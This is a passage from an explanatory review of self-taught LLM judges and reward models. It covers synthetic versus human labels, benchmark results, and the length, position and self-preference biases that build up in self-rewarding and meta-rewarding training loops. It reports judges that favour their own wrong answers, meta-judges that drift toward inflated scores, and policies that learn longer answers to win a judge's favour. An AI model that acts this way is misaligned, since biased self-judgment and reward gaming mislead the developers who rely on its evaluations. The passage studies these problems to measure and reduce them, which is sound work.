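The synthetic judge's good overall score comes from Chat Hard, where it beat the scalar model by 3.9 points and the human-labelled judge by at least seven. About half of the Chat Hard pairs were made in much the same way as the synthetic training pairs, which probably helped. On Reasoning, the synthetic judge trailed the scalar model by almost ten points. Averaged over the three sections other than Chat Hard, it scored 89.7, compared with 91.3 for the human-labelled judge in round three and 91.6 for the scalar model.

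### What else differed between the two runs?

The synthetic run lasted five rounds, one more than the HelpSteer2 run. After four rounds, the synthetic run scored 87.7 and the HelpSteer2 run scored 87.0. That gap is about as large as the variation Wang and colleagues saw when they shuffled the order of the answers. The synthetic run also used about twice as much data, and all its prompts were WildChat requests classed as reasoning.

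The labels measured different things, too. HelpSteer2's annotators score each answer on five qualities, and Wang and colleagues combined the scores into

0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence + 0.55 × complexity − 0.4 × verbosity

The answer with the higher total counts as better. Two otherwise equal answers tie if one is a point more correct but two points more verbose. The label on a synthetic pair records only which answer was written for the original instruction. The heavy weight on correctness may explain why one round of training on HelpSteer2 raised the Reasoning score to 86.7, while one round on synthetic pairs raised it to only 82.6.

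The scalar model's 88.8 also suggests that HelpSteer2 contains more useful information than the loop extracted from it. With so many differences, the result is best treated as a tie on RewardBench, which is still impressive for a judge that needed no new human labels.

### Does it help to mix the two kinds of data?

Wang and colleagues also trained judges for one round on mixtures of synthetic and HelpSteer2 pairs. The table gives RewardBench scores in percent.

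| Synthetic : HelpSteer2 | Overall | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 0 | 83.5 | 70.6 | 84.2 | 81.6 |
| 5 : 1 | 85.8 | 72.6 | 88.0 | 85.3 |
| 2 : 1 | 83.3 | 68.9 | 84.7 | 82.3 |
| 1 : 1 | 84.2 | 68.1 | 88.1 | 83.6 |
| 1 : 2 | 85.8 | 71.1 | 89.1 | 85.7 |
| 1 : 5 | 84.7 | 68.1 | 88.9 | 84.4 |
| 0 : 1 | 85.6 | 70.0 | 88.8 | 86.7 |

The two best mixtures beat HelpSteer2 alone by 0.2 points, which is negligible. There is also no obvious reason why a 5:1 mixture should beat a 2:1 mixture by 2.5 points, so much of the variation is probably chance. If retraining a judge can move its score by a point or two, the synthetic judge's 1.3-point lead in the main comparison is weak evidence too.

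In another experiment, they fine-tuned a model on HelpSteer2 first and then had it write the traces for the synthetic loop. The resulting judge scored 87.0 after one round and 86.6 after two. The judge trained without human labels scored 86.0 after two rounds and 87.5 after three. The human labels saved a round or two, but there's no sign that they raised the judge's eventual score.

### Rivals with more data

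By early 2025, self-taught judges were competing with judges trained on much larger datasets. Saha and colleagues compared EvalPlanner with Skywork-Critic, a judge trained on 80,000 preference pairs. They describe the training data for such competing judges as typically human-annotated. Both judges in the table below have 70 billion parameters and are based on Llama 3.1. The last three columns show position-consistent accuracy.

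| Judge | Training pairs | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | FollowBenchEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic | 80,000 | 93.3 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 52.2 |
| EvalPlanner | 22,000 | 93.9 | 80.0 | 50.9 | 56.6 |

EvalPlanner won clearly on RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge can ignore length and formatting. It led by about nine pairs on FollowBenchEval but lost by about 22 on JudgeBench, where it did hardly better than the untrained Llama, which scored 50.3. A third judge, trained on 680,000 pairs, scored 92.7 on RewardBench. A judge trained on 22,000 synthetic pairs could therefore compete with judges trained on a much larger supply of mostly human labels, at least on some tests.

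The largest Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model released in July 2025, outscored the 8-billion-parameter *J1*. Both models start from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The Skywork model scored 96.4 on RewardBench, compared with 85.7 for J1, and 92.8 on RM-Bench, compared with 73.4.

That isn't a fair test of human against constructed labels, because the scalar model learned from 26 million pairs, about 1,200 times as many as J1, and people checked only a small share of them. Data quality clearly mattered too. When Liu, Zeng and colleagues added 12 million uncurated pairs to an early version of their training set, the reward model didn't beat the one they had started with. A model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs beat the average score of the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. But that is still 13 times as many pairs as J1 used, and it's unknown how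 well a judge would do if it were trained on that many constructed pairs.

Some of the published gaps are also smaller than they look. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 80.0 on JudgeBench and the 70-billion-parameter J1 scored 60.0, but J1's score counts a pair only if the verdict is right in both orders of the two answers. When each order is scored separately, J1 averages 70.8% (68.9% in one order and 72.6% in the other), about the same as the 70.2% scored by INF-ORM, an earlier scalar model of the same size.

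A model's format also matters. DeepSeek trained a 27-billion-parameter scalar reward model and a judge of the same size, DeepSeek-GRM, on 237,000 preference pairs. Without voting, the judge scored lower than the scalar model on both parts of PPE. So when a scalar model trained on human labels beats a self-taught judge, the labels may explain only part of the difference.

### Labels from users' reactions

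*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used human feedback without asking anyone to compare answers. It labelled answers in WildChat by what the user typed next. A reply such as "no, I asked for the train to Leeds" marks the previous answer as bad. A language model sorted these replies by how satisfied the user seemed, which gave 186,000 labelled answers. Scalar reward models built on Qwen3 then learned to predict the level of satisfaction.

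The 8-billion-parameter version scored 86.0 on RewardBench, about the same as J1 at that size. It beat J1 by two points on the human-preference part of PPE and by six on the correctness part, though the two started from different models.

Users' reactions contain systematic errors of their own. People often complain when a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, even though the refusal is right. Peng and colleagues corrected about 572 such labels. Without those corrections, the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on pairs where the refusal was the better answer fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. Labels from real people can therefore train a reward model to make errors, just as badly constructed labels can.

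### Better at correctness than at preference?

Wang and colleagues' judge gained 12 to 13 points on RewardBench, but its agreement with people on MT-Bench rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%. Its average accuracy on HelpSteer2 rose more, from 65.5% to 71.0%. People labelled HelpSteer2, but correctness has the largest weight in the labels, so that gain doesn't necessarily mean the judge predicts people's preferences better.

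The MT-Bench results by category are consistent with this. Agreement rose from 73.8% to 81.8% on coding and from 80.0% to 82.5% on mathematics, but fell from 70.0% to 68.5% on writing and from 78.8% to 75.2% on role-play. But each category has only ten questions, and the mathematics figure had dropped to 73.3% one round earlier, so these changes are at most suggestive.

PPE's two parts give a clearer view. The table shows scores in percent.

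| Model | Data for training as a judge or reward model | Human preference | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | None | 65.9 | 65.7 |
| EvalPlanner 70B | 22,000 constructed pairs | 65.6 | 70.2 |
| J1 70B | 22,000 constructed pairs | 66.3 | 72.9 |
| Llama 70B with R1's reasoning | None | 66.1 | 71.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 56.4 | 54.7 |
| J1 8B | 22,000 constructed pairs | 60.3 | 59.2 |
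| WildReward 8B | 186,000 user reactions | 62.5 | 65.6 |
| DeepSeek-GRM 27B | 237,000 pairs | 64.7 | 59.8 |
| DeepSeek scalar 27B | 237,000 pairs | 68.3 | 66.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3-0.6B | 26 million pairs | 65.3 | 68.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3-8B | 26 million pairs | 70.6 | 75.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama-3.1-8B | 26 million pairs | 77.3 | 83.4 |

At 70 billion parameters, J1 gained 7.2 points on correctness and 0.4 on preference. EvalPlanner gained 4.5 points on correctness and lost 0.3 on preference. With about 10,200 preference pairs, each preference score has a margin of error of roughly 0.9 points, so neither judge's agreement with voters clearly changed.

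The natural explanation is that a judge learns what its labels contain. Constructed labels teach it to check whether an answer fits the instruction or reaches the right result, but they contain no information about whether people prefer three warm sentences or a longer speech with jokes. The gold answers for mathematics may also have contributed to J1's gains on correctness, although those gains weren't confined to mathematics.

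The smaller J1 fits this explanation less well, because it gained 3.9 points on preference and 4.5 on correctness from the same data. Perhaps the 8-billion-parameter Llama had already learned preferences from Meta's tuning but applied them poorly, and practice helped it apply them better. The 70-billion-parameter model may have had little room to improve in this way.

The pattern also appears without any training on judgments. The Llama model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's reasoning scored 5.4 points higher than the original Llama-3.3-70B on correctness, but only 0.2 points higher on preference. Better reasoning helps a model find a false step in a proof, but it may not help it predict which of two decent answers a person preferred.

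### Have judges reached the limit of human agreement?

Human disagreement limits how well any judge can score. The 81% agreement between two human graders on MT-Bench roughly indicates that limit. Suppose each grader independently sides with the majority view with probability q on every pair. Two graders then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², so 81% agreement means q is about 0.89. A judge that always picked the majority view would therefore match a single grader about 89% of the time.

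If people instead agree completely on some pairs and split evenly on the rest, the same judge would score 81%. The limit is therefore between 81% and 89%. Wang and colleagues' final judge scored 78.9% and GPT-4 scored 79.2%, so judges can still improve on this benchmark, but perhaps not by much.

Disagreement also hides real progress. If a judge picks the majority's answer on a share a of the pairs, it matches individual votes on a share

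(1 − q) + a(2q − 1)

If q is 0.75, a judge that gets 7.2 points better at picking the majority's answer should match 3.6 points more of the votes. J1 gained only 0.4. Disagreement among voters could shrink 7.2 points to 0.4 by itself only if q were about 0.53, but then even a perfect judge would match only 53% of the votes, and many models in the table match more than 65%. So disagreement can't easily explain the whole difference, unless J1 improved mainly on pairs where people were evenly split.

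The Skywork results suggest that judges can score well above J1's 66.3% on preference. Even the 0.6-billion-parameter version comes within a point of the 70-billion-parameter J1, and the best one is 11 points ahead. Any overlap between the Skywork models' public training data and the votes in the test would inflate their scores. But they also did well on correctness, where the best one leads J1 by about as much, so its advantage evidently goes beyond knowing what people prefer.

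Creative writing tests more directly whether a judge can learn taste. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) starts with pairs of Reddit stories, labelled by which got more votes. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on 21,000 of these pairs predicted the story with more votes in 79% of new pairs. This figure isn't comparable with accuracy on PPE, where each label is a single vote, because the Reddit votes come from many readers and the dataset keeps only clear cases.

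The 32-billion-parameter model then labelled stories for smaller judges to learn from. A 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with it 60.0% of the time before training and 83.2% after GRPO. Training the small judge on its own correct reasoning traces, as in STaR, raised agreement to only 60.7%. With GRPO, a small judge can therefore learn a good deal about taste from labels that reflect it. But one model's judgments are easier to learn than a crowd's, so the gain doesn't show how much better the judge became at predicting people's preferences.

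One could separate these explanations by training two copies of the same seed model, one on human-labelled pairs and the other on an equal number of constructed pairs from the same prompts, and then testing both judges on the two parts of PPE.

### Which judge trains a better policy?

*Thinking LLMs* (2024) comes closest to comparing the two kinds of judge in training. It trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with two sources of reward: the 70-billion-parameter judge from Wang and colleagues, and ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter scalar model trained on about a million preference pairs.

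In each round, the policy wrote eight answers to each of 5,000 synthetic instructions, and DPO trained it on the best and worst. ArmoRM scored each answer once, but the self-taught judge had to compare every pair in both orders, for a total of 56 comparisons per instruction. Its verdicts were converted into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. One version of the policy answered directly, and another wrote hidden thoughts first. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, corrected for answer length.

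| Round | Direct, self-taught judge | Direct, ArmoRM | Thoughts first, self-taught judge | Thoughts first, ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.9 | 24.9 | 17.3 | 17.3 |
| 1 | 34.8 | 35.3 | 32.0 | 33.8 |
| 2 | 40.3 | 43.2 | 40.2 | 44.1 |
| 3 | 43.6 | 45.7 | 47.6 | 49.8 |
| 4 | 42.6 | 48.1 | 46.8 | 51.1 |

The self-taught judge works as a source of reward, since it raised the direct policy's win rate by almost 19 points in three rounds. But ArmoRM did better in every round with both versions of the policy, and its lead was largest at the end, when the self-taught judge had stopped producing gains. ArmoRM was also smaller and needed much less compute.

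GPT-4 graded the answers, so the result doesn't show which policy people would prefer. The two sources of reward also differ in size, format and amount of training data. Liu, Zeng and colleagues point out that language models produced many of the labels in public preference data, so a million such pairs aren't necessarily a million human opinions.

Accuracy alone doesn't settle the comparison, because a more accurate judge can produce a worse policy. Raychev and colleagues trained one set of judges with GRPO to reason before giving a verdict, and fine-tuned another set to give only a letter. The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories at every size, but the letter-only judges produced policies with a higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings. When the judge and the policy had 4 billion parameters each, the policy peaked at 961 Elo points with the letter-only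 judge and 803 with the reasoning judge. The policy trained with the reasoning judge later fell to 501, below the 542 reached with an untrained reasoning judge.

The 32-billion-parameter model that rated these policies also gives only a letter, which might favour judges of the same kind. A smaller check with a different rater was inconclusive. But other papers report similar results. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) found that its 1.8- and 7-billion-parameter reward models did about equally well on preference tests, but the larger one was much better for training policies. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) trained reward models for images and text without human labels, and found that their benchmark ranking didn't predict which would choose the best answers from a set.

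## Does training on its own judgments strengthen a judge's biases?

Filtering by verdict weakens a bias that leads the judge to wrong verdicts, but keeps one that happens to lead to right ones. Suppose users ask for the capital of Australia, and the judge tends to favour longer answers. If the longer answers happen to be the correct ones, filtering keeps that bias.

- One pair sets "Canberra" against three confident sentences about Sydney. A trace that picks the longer answer contradicts the constructed label, so the program discards it.
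- Another pair sets two sentences about Canberra against "Sydney". The trace picks the longer answer for its detail, the label agrees, and the trace becomes training data.
- In a third case, the judge sees that Sydney is wrong and picks Canberra, but it also writes that short answers are usually careless. The remark doesn't change the verdict, so the filter can't catch it.

DPO and GRPO have the same limitation when their training signal depends only on the verdict. Whether self-training strengthens a bias therefore depends largely on how often the verdicts that bias favors match the labels.

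### When the better answer is usually longer

Suppose half of a judge's traces compare the content of the answers and reach the right verdict 70% of the time, while the other half simply pick the longer answer. Let s be the share of length-based traces and c the share of pairs in which the longer answer is better. With one trace per pair, the share of length-based traces among those that pass the filter is

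s′ = sc / (sc + 0.7(1 − s))

The table shows what happens if each new judge reproduces the mixture it was trained on.

| Pairs in which the longer answer is better | Length-based traces at the start | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 30% | 1% |
| 50% | 50% | 42% | 16% |
| 70% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 50% | 53% | 66% |
| 95% | 50% | 58% | 82% |

The judge's length bias grows when picking the longer answer is right more often than the judge's other reasoning is, which here means in more than 70% of pairs. The same training set could therefore weaken a strong judge's length bias but strengthen a weak judge's.

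Drawing up to 15 traces per pair, as Wang and colleagues do, helps in this example because nearly every pair in which the shorter answer is better then yields a trace based on content. If the longer answer is better in 80% of pairs, the share of length-based traces falls to 47% in the first round and eventually settles at about a third. Real draws are less independent than those in the example, so the benefit would be smaller.

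Developers could check the training data for a bias toward longer answers by counting how often the longer answer in a pair wins. If it wins too often, they can drop some of those pairs until longer and shorter answers win equally often. Wang and colleagues don't report this count for their data. They instruct the judge to ignore length, but they don't test whether the instruction works.

Lin and colleagues address length when they make the pairs. The altered answer should be as long as the original. Their caption prompts vary the requested length and include sample captions in the styles of ChatGPT, Claude, Qwen, Llama and Gemini, so that the captions don't all have the model's default style.

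In individual pairs, the better answer can still be the longer one. In the red bus example, the correct description is also the longer one. The second judge still began its reasoning by praising that description's detail, as the first had, and both traces would pass the filter.

### Has anyone measured length bias in self-taught judges?

The gap between a judge's scores on RM-Bench's easy and hard comparisons is one test of length and style bias. Self-training raised the overall RM-Bench scores of both EvalPlanner and J1, but an overall score can be high despite a length bias. The larger J1 scored 82.7%, which a judge could match with only 48% on the hard comparisons if it got all the others right.

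Neither Wang and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues report length or style bias by round, so their results don't show whether the training loop strengthened it. Accuracy can't show this either. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four judges, found length bias in all but a Skywork model, and warns that agreement with human preferences can obscure such differences.

### Do judges favour their own answers?

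Self-preference is harder to measure than length bias, because a judge that picks its own answer may have written the better one. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 each compare its own summaries of 2,000 news articles with summaries by the other two models and by people. Each model judged every pair in both orders.

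Panickssery and colleagues recorded the average probability that each model preferred its own summary to another model's. If GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 made the same judgments when comparing their summaries, their probabilities would add up to 1. For example, GPT-4 might prefer its own summary with probability 0.6 and GPT-3.5 might prefer its own with probability 0.4. The sum was greater than 1 for every pair of models, so the models disagreed in a way that favoured their own work.

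The models could also recognise their own summaries to some extent, GPT-4 with 73.5% accuracy. Fine-tuning on summaries of 500 articles raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90%. Across the fine-tuned versions, self-preference rose roughly linearly with self-recognition. On one of the two datasets, swapping the labels that named each summary's author reversed the preferences of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

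Panickssery and colleagues suspect that models prefer their own output because they recognize it, though they acknowledge that a correlation can't prove this. Versions fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as comparing length, showed the same linear relationship between recognition and preference. Fine-tuning for recognition also made the models more confident in general, which could have pushed both measures away from 0.5.

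### Deserved and undeserved self-preference

Researchers can tell when a judge is right to prefer its own work by using questions with known answers. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven other models. The tasks were 500 competition mathematics problems (MATH500), 1,000 exam questions from MMLU, and the programming problems in MBPP+.

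The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chose its own mathematics answer in 55% of all comparisons. Most of this self-preference was deserved, because when it chose its own answer and only one of the two was correct, its own was correct 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. On mathematics and MMLU, stronger models were generally more likely to prefer their own wrong answers over correct ones, although they gave fewer wrong answers.

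The 86% is based on few mistakes because the model solved most of the problems. It is also an unweighted average over the seven opponents, so an opponent with only a handful of cases counts as much as any other.

Reasoning before the verdict reduced undeserved self-preference. For five models on mathematics, the average rate was 50% when they gave only a verdict and 29% when they reasoned first. It was 22% for related models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's long reasoning, but those models also wrote different answers, so the drop from 29% to 22% can't be attributed to the reasoning alone. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, reasoning first cut the rate on MMLU only from 48% to 41%.

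### Is it self-preference or just a hard question?

A model that gets a question wrong will often fail to recognise the right answer too, so it might accept any model's wrong answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If a judge picks its own wrong answer 50% of the time and the other model's 45% of the time, only the five-point difference counts as self-preference.

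The table gives results for two models. The first number in each cell is the average probability, in percent, that the judge chooses its own wrong answer. The second is how many percentage points higher that is than the probability for other models' wrong answers.

| Judge | MATH500 | MBPP+ | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21.4 (−3.8) | 38.7 (+9.0) | 65.4 (+23.3) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 54.1 (+20.0) | 25.8 (+10.3) | 62.0 (+19.3) |

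Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained after this correction, and about half of the earlier findings were still statistically significant. Some of the remaining self-preference was large, especially on MMLU and for the bigger Qwen models. Because the two wrong answers may also differ in how convincing they are, Roytburg and colleagues ran a check using only replacements with the same incorrect answer, and got similar but less precise results.

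The correction also changes the case for reasoning as a remedy. Roytburg and colleagues found that reasoning before judging reduced the excess in some cases, but increased it for Qwen models and often on MMLU. This can be consistent with the earlier result, because reasoning can help a judge reject wrong answers in general without closing the gap between how it treats its own wrong answers and those of other models. The general error also matters when training a policy, because a wrong answer that the judge accepts earns a reward whichever model wrote it.

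### Equal answers to open-ended questions

Open-ended questions have no answer key, so another way to test for self-preference is to compare answers of similar quality. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, collected answers from 20 models to 100 everyday requests. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. Each model then judged pairs that included its own answer. A pair counted as self-preference only if the model picked its own answer in both orders.

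Some judges are more decisive than others, so Yang and colleagues subtracted a baseline measured on pairs that other models had written. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in 74% of pairs against a baseline of 43%, a bias of +31 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own in 19% against a baseline of 42%, a bias of −23 points. Of the 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three showed little bias.

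The baseline corrects for verdicts that change with the order of the answers, but not for the judge's preference for certain kinds of answer. The formula counts every pair of other models' answers in both orders, so the baseline is half the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict both times. A model that writes long answers and prefers them when judging would still appear to favour itself. The definition of equal quality also depends on two models' preferences. On deliberately difficult cases, Yang and colleagues' classification agreed with that of three human experts on 79.8% of pairs.

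Two other studies from 2026 use different controls. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* compares how a model ranks its own medical answer with how outside judges rank the same answer. If the outside judges rank it third on average and the model ranks it first, the bias is two places. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, the scores of ten judges before correction ranged from 1.09 points higher for their own answers (Kimi K2.6) to 0.90 points lower (Qwen3.6-35B-A3B). The study reports that this apparent self-preference disappeared with controls.

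Yang and colleagues also tried a remedy that needs no training. The judge picks the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer that wins most of these five comparisons wins overall. This makes it harder for one familiar feature, such as the judge's usual formatting, to decide the overall result. They report that the method reduced self-preference bias by 31.5% on average.

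### What the loop can do to self-preference

In Wang and colleagues' main experiment, Llama learned to judge pairs of answers written by Mixtral, so the labels could neither reward nor penalise a preference for Llama's own answers. When Llama wrote both answers in each pair, the labels still contained no information about whether it would judge another model's answers fairly against its own.

Majority answers are riskier than gold answers as training labels. Suppose nine of a model's 16 attempts at the train problem end in the wrong arrival time, 12:05, and three end in the right one, 12:15. Lin and colleagues' method would label 12:05 as better and reward the judge for preferring its own error, whereas training on gold answers would penalise that preference. On questions where the majority is usually wrong, majority labels should increase undeserved self-preference, though Lin and colleagues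 didn't test this.

Inserted errors could also preserve self-preference, which *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) describes as a tendency to give higher scores to text that resembles what the judge would write itself. If the errors a model inserts make its answers less typical of its own writing, a judge that prefers typical text will often agree with the label, so the filter won't remove that preference.

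Llama-3.3-70B, a seed model for EvalPlanner and J1, showed a bias of −15 points in the equal-quality test. The smaller J1 seed, Llama-3.1-8B, was at −6. So on open-ended requests, these models don't start with a self-preference that training could strengthen. But the 70-billion-parameter model did favour its own wrong answers on MMLU, so a test should cover both kinds of task. It could simply give the seed model and each round's judge the same fixed pairs of answers, some including the seed's own. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues report such a test.

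### Judges and their relatives

A judge can also favour answers from models related to it. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), judges never score their own answers, so any remaining preference must be for their model family. The paper notes that earlier studies found that judges favoured models from their own family even when they used rubrics, and that judges also favoured models that behave like them.

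A judge and a policy can also be related through training data. If a policy learns from text that the judge or a related model wrote, the judge may later reward the policy for sounding familiar. Researchers call this preference leakage, after a 2025 paper of that title, and Lin and colleagues list it among the dangers of uncontrolled synthetic data. Removing the judge's own answers from a test doesn't solve the problem, because the policy trained on the judge's text is a different model and its answers stay in the test.

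Mixtral wrote the answers used to train Wang and colleagues' self-taught judge, as well as the reasoning traces for the first round of training, so the judge may have acquired some of Mixtral's preferences. If so, it would be a poor choice for comparing a model trained on Mixtral's text with one trained on human-written text. The constructed labels can't correct this, because Mixtral wrote both the better and the worse answer in each pair.

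One could measure the effect by training two copies of a policy on answers of similar quality, one on answers from Mixtral and the other on answers from an unrelated model. If people rated the copies equally, but the self-taught judge preferred the Mixtral-trained copy and the seed model didn't, self-training would be the likely cause. Wang and colleagues report no such comparison.

*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* suggests reserving one model family for evaluation and keeping it out of the systems being tested. It adds that some bias may remain because different companies train their models on overlapping text. The suggestion also fits poorly with self-training, which is inexpensive partly because one model can both write and judge answers.

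### Position bias is the one they measured

Position bias is easier to study because swapping the answers doesn't change their quality. In the 2024 summary experiments, GPT-4 reversed its preference in 25% of pairs when the order changed, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Llama 2 in 89%. Labels can correct this bias if the better answer comes first in half the pairs, because a judge that always picks the first answer is then right only half the time.

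Besides randomising the order of the answers and balancing the A and B verdicts, Wang and colleagues published accuracy in each order for every round on HelpSteer2. If a judge is right on a share p of pairs in one order, q in the other and b in both, then it is right in only one order on

p + q − 2b

of the pairs. The seed model was right 65.2% and 65.8% of the time in the two orders and 56.5% of the time in both, which gives 18.0%. The table applies the same calculation to every round.

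| Round | Right in both orders | Right in only one | Wrong in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 56.5% | 18.0% | 25.5% |
| 1 | 59.4% | 18.0% | 22.6% |
| 2 | 58.8% | 21.4% | 19.8% |
| 3 | 61.1% | 19.3% | 19.6% |
| 4 | 61.9% | 18.9% | 19.2% |
| 5 | 60.6% | 20.7% | 18.7% |

The judge became more accurate, but swapping the order of the answers changed its verdict about as often as before. The rise from 18.0% to 20.7% is too small to show that training made the problem worse, especially since the judge sampled its words partly at random. Some pairs that the seed model got wrong in both orders probably became right in one, which would increase the figure in the middle column even as the judge improved.

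On RewardBench, the final judge still leaned towards the second answer, despite these precautions and an instruction in its prompt to avoid position bias. Wang and colleagues don't give the same figures for the seed model, so the lean could be larger or smaller than before training.

Balancing the verdicts doesn't remove traces that were right only because of the order in which the answers appeared. Lin and colleagues' both-orders filter removes more of these, but they don't report how often their finished judge's verdict changes when the answers are swapped. The comparison described earlier shows a clear drop in flips and ties with J1's consistency reward.

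## What happens when the judge and the model it grades are trained together?

As a policy improves, a judge trained on a fixed set of pairs can go out of date, just as human preference data does. Training the two together should help the judge keep up. But a mistake by the judge then changes the policy's answers, which become the next round's training material.

### One model in both roles

The simplest version uses a single model as policy and judge. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, started with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. An early version of the model wrote the reasoning and scores for the judging examples, and the researchers kept those that ranked answers in the same order as human annotators had. After that, the model trained on its own scores:

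1. A separate Llama 2 chat model writes new instructions.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each instruction.
3. It scores every answer out of five, three times, with a point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. A program averages the three scores.
4. DPO trains the model to prefer the answer with the highest average to the one with the lowest. If the two scores are equal, the pair drops out.

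On AlpacaEval, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% before this loop to 15.4% after one round and 20.4% after two. Its answers also became 2.3 times as long, and these win rates aren't corrected for length. The researchers compared answers to 50 instructions without knowing which model had written them, and also preferred the later versions.

The judge seemed to improve too. Its agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% to 81.7% over the two rounds, even though the loop contained no examples of judging. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model judged better because it had become better at following instructions in general. But the test had only 541 answers, so a three-point rise could be due to chance. Training on judging examples filtered by human rankings had raised agreement much more, from 65.1% to 78.7%, before the loop began.

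### When the judge's score is the label

A constructed label can contradict the judge, for example when the judge prefers an answer that says to boil an egg for eleven minutes, though the user wants a runny yolk. In a self-rewarding loop, the judge's own score decides which answer is better. If the eleven-minute answer scores highest, DPO trains the model to write more answers like it, and nothing in the loop can correct the mistake.

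Small biases also get into every pair. Suppose a judge's score is

S = Q + ½L

where Q is an answer's quality and L is its length, both measured in standard deviations. If quality and length are independent and normally distributed, the chosen answer will on average beat the rejected one in length by half as much as in quality. The policy therefore learns to write better answers and longer ones. The next round starts from those longer answers and pushes in the same direction again.

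### Judging the judgments

Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, argue that self-rewarding soon stops improving the model because it trains the model to answer but not to judge. They added a third role, the meta-judge, which compares two judgments of the same answer and picks the more accurate one. The same model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, plays all three roles after initial fine-tuning on judging examples from human-ranked answers.

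In each round, the model writes seven answers to each of 5,000 instructions and scores every answer 11 times. For each instruction, judge training uses the answer whose scores vary most. The meta-judge compares the judgments of that answer two at a time, in both orders. These comparisons give each judgment an Elo rating, and DPO trains the model to prefer the highest-rated judgment to the lowest-rated.

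Wu, Yuan and colleagues also changed how they paired answers, to stop the answers from getting longer. Each pair used the shortest good answer as the chosen one and the longest bad answer as the rejected one. In the last round's setting, if the best answer to an instruction scores 4.8 and the worst 3.8, answers scoring 4.4 or higher count as equally good, and those scoring 4.2 or lower count as equally bad.

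The table compares this method with self-rewarding that uses the same length rule but no meta-judge. AlpacaEval win rates are corrected for length, and the last two columns show the judge's agreement with human rankings. All figures are percentages.

| Round | AlpacaEval, self-rewarding | AlpacaEval, meta-rewarding | Human agreement, self-rewarding | Human agreement, meta-rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
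| Start | 25.5 | 25.5 | 63.2 | 63.2 |
| 1 | 26.9 | 27.9 | 63.0 | 57.7 |
| 2 | 30.4 | 32.7 | 64.1 | 66.6 |
| 3 | 34.9 | 35.5 | 60.2 | 63.4 |
| 4 | 35.5 | 39.4 | 61.5 | 63.0 |

The policy improved in every round and ended about four points ahead of plain self-rewarding, but the judge did not clearly improve. Its agreement with people peaked in round two and finished where it had started. On 170 pairs labelled by GPT-4, the final judge agreed with 57.4% of the labels, hardly more than the original Llama's 56.0%. Wu, Yuan and colleagues suggest that human agreement dropped because the model's answers had shifted away from the human-written ones in the test.

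The judge was trained only in the first two rounds, because the meta-judge had developed strong biases. When two judgments gave different scores, the meta-judge picked the higher score 63% of the time at first and 98% of the time one round later. Training on these choices raised the judge's average score from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to distinguish a good answer from a better one.

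Position bias grew as well. When two judgments gave the same score, the share of wins for the one shown first rose from 48% to 88%. Wu, Yuan and colleagues had tried to prevent this by giving less weight to wins from the favoured position. This weighting stops the bias from deciding the winner, but when the judgment shown first wins in both orders, the two results cancel and the comparison doesn't show which judgment is better.

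Adding another layer of judging therefore recreates the problem at a higher level, because the meta-judge also has no outside label to correct it. The meta-judge became biased within a single round.

### Why does self-rewarding stop working?

Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, blame errors in the labels that build up from round to round. They tested versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 with about 7 billion parameters. Written scores from models this small were so unreliable that performance fell in the first round. In their main experiments, they instead scored an answer y to an instruction x by

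r(x, y) = log πₜ(y | x) − log π₀(y | x)

which measures how much more likely the current model πₜ is to write the answer than the starting model π₀ was. The model writes no reasoning, so this is not a judge in the usual sense, but the loop has the same circular structure. Whatever training has already made more likely gets a higher score.

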